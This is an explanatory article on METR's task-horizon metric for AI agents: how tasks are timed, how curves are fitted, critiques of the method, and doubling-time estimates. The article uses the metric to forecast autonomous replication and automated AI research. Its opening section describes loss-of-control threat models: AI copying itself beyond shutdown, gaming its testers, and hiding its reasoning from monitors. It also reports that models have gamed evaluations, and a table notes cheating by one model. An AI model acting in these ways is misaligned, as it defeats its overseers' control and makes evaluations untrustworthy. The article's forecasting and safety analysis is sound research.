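# Forecasting dangerous AI autonomy from the length of tasks AI agents can complete

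## The two dangers and the argument for forecasting them

The task horizon of an AI system is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of task horizons is now one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasters extend the chart's rising line to predict when AI systems will be able to copy and sustain themselves without human help, and when they will be able to do AI research without human researchers. Either ability could put AI systems beyond human control.

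An AI agent is an AI model, now usually a language model, connected to a program that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent repairing software can open the files, change them, run the program, read the error message and try again.

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do when testers try to get its best performance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or evaluator calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, reports that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on such evaluations. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set one threshold roughly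 where AI doubles the pace of the company's own progress.

### Autonomous replication and AI research automation

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains money and computers, copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. Today a company's control over its models is partly physical, because it holds the model files and the machines that run them, and it can switch those machines off. The company could not switch off a system that paid for its own machines elsewhere, and each further copy would make it harder for anyone to find and stop them all. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication outside human control, along with the development of biological or nuclear weapons, among the highly complex and dangerous actions that a sufficiently capable AI could perform. The task horizon is evidence only about whether an agent is able to replicate, not about whether it is inclined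 to.

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering with little or no human labour. It could lead to a loss of control, though less directly, as David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, explained to Daniel Filan in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Developers now need computing power, data, money and skilled labour to make better models. If AI systems could supply the labour, progress might become very rapid, with each generation of models helping to build the next, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. The developer's reasons for believing its models are safe might then stop holding when its staff had the least time to notice. A model that understood how its testers worked could game their tests. Overseers who check a model's written reasoning for warning signs might find nothing wrong because the reasoning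 that mattered didn't appear there. Rein also worries that a single organisation could gain a great deal of power this way.

AI models have reportedly gamed tests already. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a prominent case of models putting a good evaluation score ahead of their designers' wishes.

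People who agree about the automation of research disagree about whether it would lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two claims separately. New ideas need experiments and experiments need computing power, so a company with a million automated researchers might still be held back by a shortage of computing power. Davidson thinks that recent evidence of faster progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of this objection, but that the shortage could still slow progress later. Even without runaway progress, there would be some reason for concern, because a company whose research needed hardly any people would have fewer people who understood how its newest model was developed.

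### Why a date matters

A developer that ignored forecasts and only tested each model after training, adding safeguards when a test called for them, would be too late for some decisions. It has to decide whether to start a training run, and how well to guard the model against theft during the run, before there is a finished model to test. It may also want to use the model inside the company on the first day. Testing a single model takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Adding safeguards takes longer still if they need new equipment, staff and procedures, plausibly months. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the working time that researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because researchers moved over from other work, according to OpenAI's *Research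 acceleration* (2026).

Events in the autumn of 2026 show how late people can learn that AI has crossed a threshold. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying AI research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance because AI systems help to build AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the group's finding that Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The group attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers were still in charge, but acceleration is a matter of degree and can begin long before automation is complete. Anthropic was using the models behind the speed-up internally and had not released them, so a check at public release would have come too late to catch it.

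METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reads the published findings as showing that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study behind those findings and saw only the public version. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D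 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the general point that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Judging whether they will catch up requires an estimate of how much time is left.

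That estimate can be useful without being exact. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI forecasts to the scenarios of defence planners, who prepare for a plausible and grave contingency without first agreeing on its probability. They advise governments to fix observable triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if the most consequential abilities arrive in the late 2020s. Language models did the primary drafting of the report, under the direction and review of human researchers, so its advice is better judged on its reasoning than on its authority. The researchers also argue that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given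 policy would change that chance.

### Human time, task horizon and crossing date

Human time is how long a task takes a skilled person, or how long an expert estimates it would take. In one of Rein's examples, somebody has to process a table of 50 or 100 rows with a script of 20 or 30 lines. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30 minutes, so the choice of person matters. METR times people who have the relevant skill but are new to the project, so its human times are closer to those of a freelancer or a new hire than to those of somebody who has worked on the same code for years.

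An agent's task horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability. If an agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because the agent reaches that reliability only on easier tasks. METR calls this measure the "time horizon".

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person. The term leads many readers to think that the agent can work for two hours on its own, a mistake METR corrects in the first answer of its list of frequently asked questions. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they manage to complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent only a fraction of that time. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. If it solves a thousand one-hour mathematics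 problems in a row, it may run for days, but METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are unrelated. METR treats work as one long task only when its parts depend on one another, as when a programmer repairs one fault in a complex system and thereby uncovers the next.

The doubling time is the time it takes for the longest task horizon of any AI agent to double. The crossing date is the date AI systems are forecast to reach a capability threshold. Suppose, for example, that the longest 50% horizon today is two hours and doubles every six months, and that a developer considers 32 hours dangerous. Reaching 32 hours would take four doublings, so the crossing date would be two years away.

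### The argument in five premises

The sum is easy. What it takes for granted is harder, and comes to five premises:

1. The task horizon measures a real ability of AI agents.
2. The task horizon has grown at a known rate.
3. It will continue to grow in a known way.
4. What agents can do in tests carries over to real work.
5. Each of the two dangers corresponds to some task horizon.

One sign that task length tracks a real ability is METR's early finding that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than performing any single step. Rein thinks the measure therefore captures something that ordinary examinations miss, since the same models that answer olympiad mathematics questions have stumbled over errands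 not much harder than booking a flight. A more basic doubt is whether the scale shows how much ability has grown. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* grants that benchmarks mostly rank models in the right order, but argues that a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Task horizons have less of this problem than most scores because they are measured in hours, but going from one hour to two may not be as large a gain in ability as going from 100 hours to 200.

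The growth rate is the best documented part of the argument, within the range that the tests cover. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months for the years since 2019, and later estimates are shorter. But in May 2026 METR warned that the fixed set of test tasks it then used gave unreliable results at the top of the range, above 16 hours.

Past data cannot show that the growth will continue. Rein called good forecasts "really, really hard" and pointed out that spending on AI training may also have grown exponentially, which it cannot do forever. The growth could also speed up. AI systems that accelerate AI research, one of the two dangers, would presumably make the task horizon grow faster too, and so could change the trend that forecasters use to predict when that danger will arrive.

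METR says its test tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, and a program can check the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that AI companies have published about their own staff's work to argue that the test results badly overstate what agents can do in real research. If he is right, the curve may be accurate for the test tasks but still give the wrong date for dangerous autonomy.

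METR claims little about the horizon at which each danger begins. When Rein was asked what horizon would signal that AI had begun to drive its own progress, he said METR would become much more concerned at 40 hours, a working week, but added that "we don't really know". Filan raised an objection on AXRP that applies to any threshold. If recursive self-improvement needs five different abilities, a system with four of them is very different from one with all five, and an average over many tasks could hide that difference. The problem is worse for autonomous replication, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while a system that had to support itself would also need to earn money and deal with people who wanted to shut it down. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable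 work.

A crossing date depends on all five premises, so it is at most as reliable as the weakest of them. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The errors could also go in either direction. Poor carry-over to real work would make the true date later than the forecast, while AI-driven acceleration would make it earlier. When Kwa and colleagues estimated the arrival of agents that can do a month's work, their 80% interval was about two years wide, but it covered only the noise in their measurements. They said most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and doubts about carry-over, which the interval did not include.

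## How a task horizon is measured

METR measures an agent's 50% horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running the agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. METR released its first task suite, TH1, with 170 tasks in March 2025 and its second, TH1.1, with 228 tasks in January 2026.

### The tasks and the people who set the times

Both suites draw on three collections of tasks:

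| Collection | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

One SWAA task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of two seconds. HCAST covers most of the range above a minute. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor, if possible 30 times faster.

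METR mostly writes tasks that current models fail but might complete within a year or two. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that this could bias the selection of tasks.

To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR hired "baseliners", professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of experience. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A baseliner gets the same instructions as an agent, and the same program scores the result.

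METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits times that differ by ratios, because one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average. According to Kwa's note, using the ordinary average would make the human times about 25% longer.

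RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that these people could use language models as assistants. If they did, the help probably raised the score an agent has to match.

Some tasks have no usable human time, because every baseliner failed or because METR asked nobody to try. A researcher then estimates the time, sometimes after asking an expert. The 2025 paper used such estimates for 21 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that TH1.1 uses them for 29% of its tasks.

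### From passes and failures to a horizon

An agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. It then fits this curve to the agent's results:

logit p = β(log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time of a task, and p is the probability that the agent succeeds at it. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). It is zero when t equals H, where success and failure are equally likely, so H is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off with length. Each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by e^β.

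METR chooses the values of H and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family of variants less weight to keep that family from dominating the result.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine its whole curve. The logit, or natural log of the odds, is 0 at 50% success and 1.39 at 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about 1.5. An eight-hour task is 0.73 of a doubling longer than the 50% horizon, so its logit is about −0.30 and its success rate is about 43%.

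That slope is gentle enough that an agent with a horizon of almost five hours still fails a fifth of the tasks that take a person 27 minutes, but completes more than two-fifths of those that take a working day. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the models in the original paper. When METR applied the method to other benchmarks, it excluded those on which more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, because at such low values the time a task takes a person predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much.

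Even where the method works, the measured horizon depends on the type of work. Kwa reports similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by sight. He also can't explain why OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate on freelance software jobs and their price, which ought to reflect the hours they take.

At task lengths near its horizon, where an agent's overall success rate is about 50%, it can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of these sets of attempts were all passes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, the fitted success rates would imply only about 60%. Extra attempts at the same task therefore add little information, and the horizon estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

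METR estimates this uncertainty by repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts. For Opus 4.5 on TH1, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the newer suite lowered the upper limit for this model from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

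### Why the curve cannot give a 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and their logarithm is about 4.6. This puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about seven seconds, roughly 11.3 doublings below its 50% horizon. Taken literally, this result means that a model that completes half of all five-hour software tasks is reliable at the 99% level only on tasks as short as picking a file from a list.

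The seven-second figure comes from the shape of the fitted curve; nobody counted failures at that level. The curve has only two adjustable numbers per agent, H and β, so its top can't be fitted separately. Once H and β fit the bulk of the data, they determine the 99% horizon, whether or not the agent is really that unreliable on short tasks. Kwa points out that, oddly, an agent that improves on its hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The short end of the curve also covers two different kinds of task, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks.

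Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, but TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in all. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Being unable to measure this horizon matters in practice because some work is only worth handing to an AI that succeeds at least 98% of the time.

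Failures on easy tasks distort the 50% horizon too. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task. When such failures occur, fitting them flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

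Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, and others let the curve take almost any shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simpler version of METR's curve, in which all agents share one slope, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Barry also describes a mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. These changes mostly stay within METR's published intervals. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

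The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon, and critics disagree about whether METR's estimates of it are too long or too short. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Barry's alternatives give 80% horizons even longer than METR's. A commenter under Moss's post adds that METR publishes only one human time per task, which is too little to model the errors in those times, so any estimate of the 80% horizon depends mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

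### Whether every doubling is an equal step

METR's logarithmic chart shows every doubling of the task horizon as an equal step. These steps represent equal gains in ability only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. METR's formula assumes this, since the logit of the AI's success probability falls linearly as log₂ t rises, where t is the human time.

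Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In their simpler model, they replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others. They required only that f never fall, so that longer tasks never count as easier on average. Kwa had recommended a spline for anyone with enough tasks. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each AI and found no improvement on the simple curve. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline for all the AIs, so they had far fewer numbers to estimate.

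Their other model uses item-response theory, a method for scoring exams. An examiner who knows only which students answered which questions correctly can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and each task can be easier or harder than that average. The model also allows for similarities within a task family and between repeated attempts at one task.

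The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the AIs in the data, a 25-minute task was on average only slightly harder than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability could take an AI from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain, although it is also a tenfold rise and looks the same on METR's chart.

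Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on task families left out of the fit, using twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Both models did better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve, though the differences for most individual AIs were too small to be sure of. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs the three curves are almost the same, so the new models change the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

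A commenter on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* had earlier found a hint of the flat stretch. The commenter reran the 2025 analysis with only the fully private tasks and found it hard to tell whether, among tasks shorter than one hour, longer ones were more difficult at all. Neither analysis can establish whether the flatness is true of AI in general or only of the tasks METR happened to collect.

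Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results partly supports METR's chart. Their item-response model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't use task lengths. When they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own model did. METR's straight-line formula averages over the whole suite, so it smooths out the flat stretch and tracks ability. The chart is therefore a good record of how much the AIs' ability grew, but its labels in minutes are less reliable, since an AI that METR places at ten minutes may have a different horizon.

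Forecasts have to go beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue there. If f had another flat stretch between a week and a month, a small gain in ability would lengthen horizons sharply. If f became steeper, horizons would stall while AIs kept improving.

### Who the baseliners are

METR's task lengths depend on how long a small number of people took to complete the tasks. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, calls the way METR chose these people "unscientific in the extreme". METR recruited its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 2025 paper used only 286 of their successful attempts, which Witkin calculates is about three per task. He argues that nobody can infer how long software engineers in general take from three people in one social circle.

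METR does not present its baseliners as a sample of all engineers, and a task's measured length can depend heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues compared groups on real problems in METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

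Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, $50 to $100, so slower ones earned more. But the bonuses encouraged speed. A baseliner who succeeded received half the hourly rate for each hour that people took on average, and the fastest also received the full rate for each of those hours. On a four-hour task, the bonus for being fastest was worth four hours' pay, so working slowly was a poor strategy for anybody with a chance of winning it. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* identifies a different problem with the pay, which encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks that promised more money.

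His remaining worry about HCAST is that AI models may have seen the answers. About a third of the original tasks have solutions on the public internet, and models train on much of the internet. Barry tested the later suite for this by dropping the roughly 15% of tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. The 50% horizons of most models moved by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, with almost all of the drop coming from the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems in general, so Barry suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move a result.

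Other benchmarks show similar trends, but Witkin does not accept them as confirmation. He replied to readers of Transformer that many of the benchmarks' human completion times are annotators' guesses and that AI companies aggressively tune their models on these benchmarks. He thinks the benchmarks may all be wrong in the same way.

Kwa doesn't mention Witkin in his note, but he concedes several of Witkin's points and disputes their importance. He agrees that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners and that the error bars are wide. But he writes that METR most needed to estimate the rate of growth, and that timing people consistently mattered more for this than choosing the ideal group.

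### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Kwa's defence is that multiplying every human time by the same factor moves the trend line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Suppose METR's baseliners were all twice as slow as the people it should have timed. Every human time, and therefore every horizon, would be twice as long as it should be. An agent that really improved from one hour to two would appear to improve from two hours to four, which is still one doubling over the same number of months. The whole line would be one doubling too high, but the doubling time would be correct.

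*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, measured how far this protection extends. The original analysis had treated each human time as exact. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesswork in the estimates, and calculated how these affect the horizons and doubling times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, had AI write practically all of the code, so the exact figures deserve some caution until somebody has checked them.

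Errors that vary randomly between tasks partly cancel out over a large suite, and including them widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. Recruiting baseliners through one network is therefore a more serious problem than the small number of recruits, which Witkin criticized for giving only three attempts per task, because a bias that all baseliners share doesn't cancel out.

A shift in the measured horizon still changes the date when it is forecast to cross a capability threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number of hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by a little over eight months if the doubling time is seven months.

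Baseliners failed 272 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but METR's calculation leaves these failures out and counts only the agents' failures. This makes tasks look shorter, because someone who gives up after six hours has at least shown that the task can take longer than that. Including the baseliners' failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in the reanalysis. Kwa defends leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length, such as lack of expertise, boredom or interruptions.

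*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents and people directly, by measuring the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the baseliners. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, much faster than METR's. But its standard is the human failure rate, which is a poor one because it includes failures caused by boredom.

Random errors in task length don't always cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore likely overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, and a model that passes them gets too long a horizon. Capping all human times at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. A simulation of the noise suggested a reduction of 25% to 40%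 for Opus 4.6, though Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

An error in task times changes the slope of METR's trend line if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. Suppose that the times for one-hour tasks are right, but that experts took eight hours on tasks that would have taken a typical baseliner 16. If the true horizon grew from one hour to 16 over 16 months, it doubled four times, or once every four months. METR's chart would show it reaching only eight hours, which is three doublings, or one every 5.3 months, so the trend line would understate the rate of progress. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

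The long tasks have other weaknesses. METR acknowledges that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 have measured human times. Researchers estimated the rest, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such estimate. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor insists that they were honest, but does not trust estimates made under those incentives. Inflated estimates for long tasks would make time horizons appear to grow faster than they do. The contributor also points to a downward bias in the measured times, because METR mostly stopped baseliners after eight hours and only the faster people could finish the hardest tasks and have their times counted. Nobody knows which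 bias is larger.

Kwa argues that even an error of this kind would barely change the long-run doubling time, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the human times at the long end were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by one doubling in 13, or about 8%. The argument is much weaker for recent growth, because there are only four doublings from one hour to sixteen, and the same error would change that count by a quarter. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured times.

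## How fast the task horizon has grown, and where the tests run out

In March 2023 the best AI agents had a 50% horizon of three or four minutes. By September 2026 the horizon was about a working week. METR's estimates of the doubling time over that period range from three months to more than six. The latest horizons matter most for a forecast, but they are the least certain because METR had few tasks long enough to measure them.

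### The measured series

METR published the horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 with TH1.1 in January 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reported on Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a rounded figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from The Information, a technology news site.

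| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite | Precedes the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | TH1.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | TH1.1 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min | TH1.1 | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | TH1.1 | Yes |
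| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | TH1.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | TH1.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | TH1.1 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | TH1.1 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h, depending on how METR counts cheating | – | TH1.1 | No |
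| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – | TH2 | No |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. In a January note, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for current models. Comparisons between two models are a little more precise, because all models attempt the same tasks. If the eight-hour tasks in the suite are unusually hard, every horizon comes out too short, but the ratio between two horizons changes less.

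The rise over the whole period is far larger than these errors. Opus 4.5's horizon is 91 times GPT-4's, and even the low end of its interval is about 25 times the high end of GPT-4's.

The series has gaps because METR doesn't have the staff to test every model. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The page also covers only public models, so it leaves out the stronger ones that companies use internally before release.

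### The correction of March 2026

The values marked "Yes" in the table are probably slightly too high. They date from before 3 March 2026, when METR removed a regularisation term, a penalty used to keep a fit from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The penalty had flattened METR's curves, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

When a model passes most of the suite, a small error in the slope can noticeably change its estimated horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope β of 0.5, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 6.8 hours, which is 2.77 doublings above one hour. With the same pass rate but a slope a tenth flatter, at 0.45, the horizon is 3.08 doublings above one hour, or 8.5 hours, almost a quarter longer.

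The mistake affected older models less. GPT-4's horizon lies among tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so the data determine where its curve crosses 50% almost regardless of the slope. For recent models, the crossing point is near the long end of the suite, far from most of the tasks that determine the curve.

A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's time horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes. That is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest rate METR has measured. The correction barely affects the long-run trend, but it affects comparisons between estimates from before and after March 2026. Dividing Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours by Opus 4.5's uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes slightly understates the growth between them.

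### Why the doubling time depends on the window

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. METR did this in January 2026 for three periods and for both of the suites it then had. The last row of the table gives the rate Faisal reports from METR's update of 20 November 2026.

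| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 196 days | – | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
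| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10 times |

METR describes the 196-day doubling time as seven months, the figure that Kwa and colleagues made famous, although it is closer to six and a half. Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they use 196 or 89 days. In two years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 13 hours at the slower rate and about 300 hours at the faster one.

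Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they start from different dates. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. That is 6.7 doublings in about four years, or one every seven months. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, it doubled another 6.5 times in two years and eight months, or once every five months. A single trend line through the whole period averages the slower and faster growth.

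Moving the start date by even a few months can change the estimated growth rate. The March 2023 and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Measuring from the November version to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 3.8 months. Measuring from the March version gives five months, because it includes the eight months in which the horizon barely grew.

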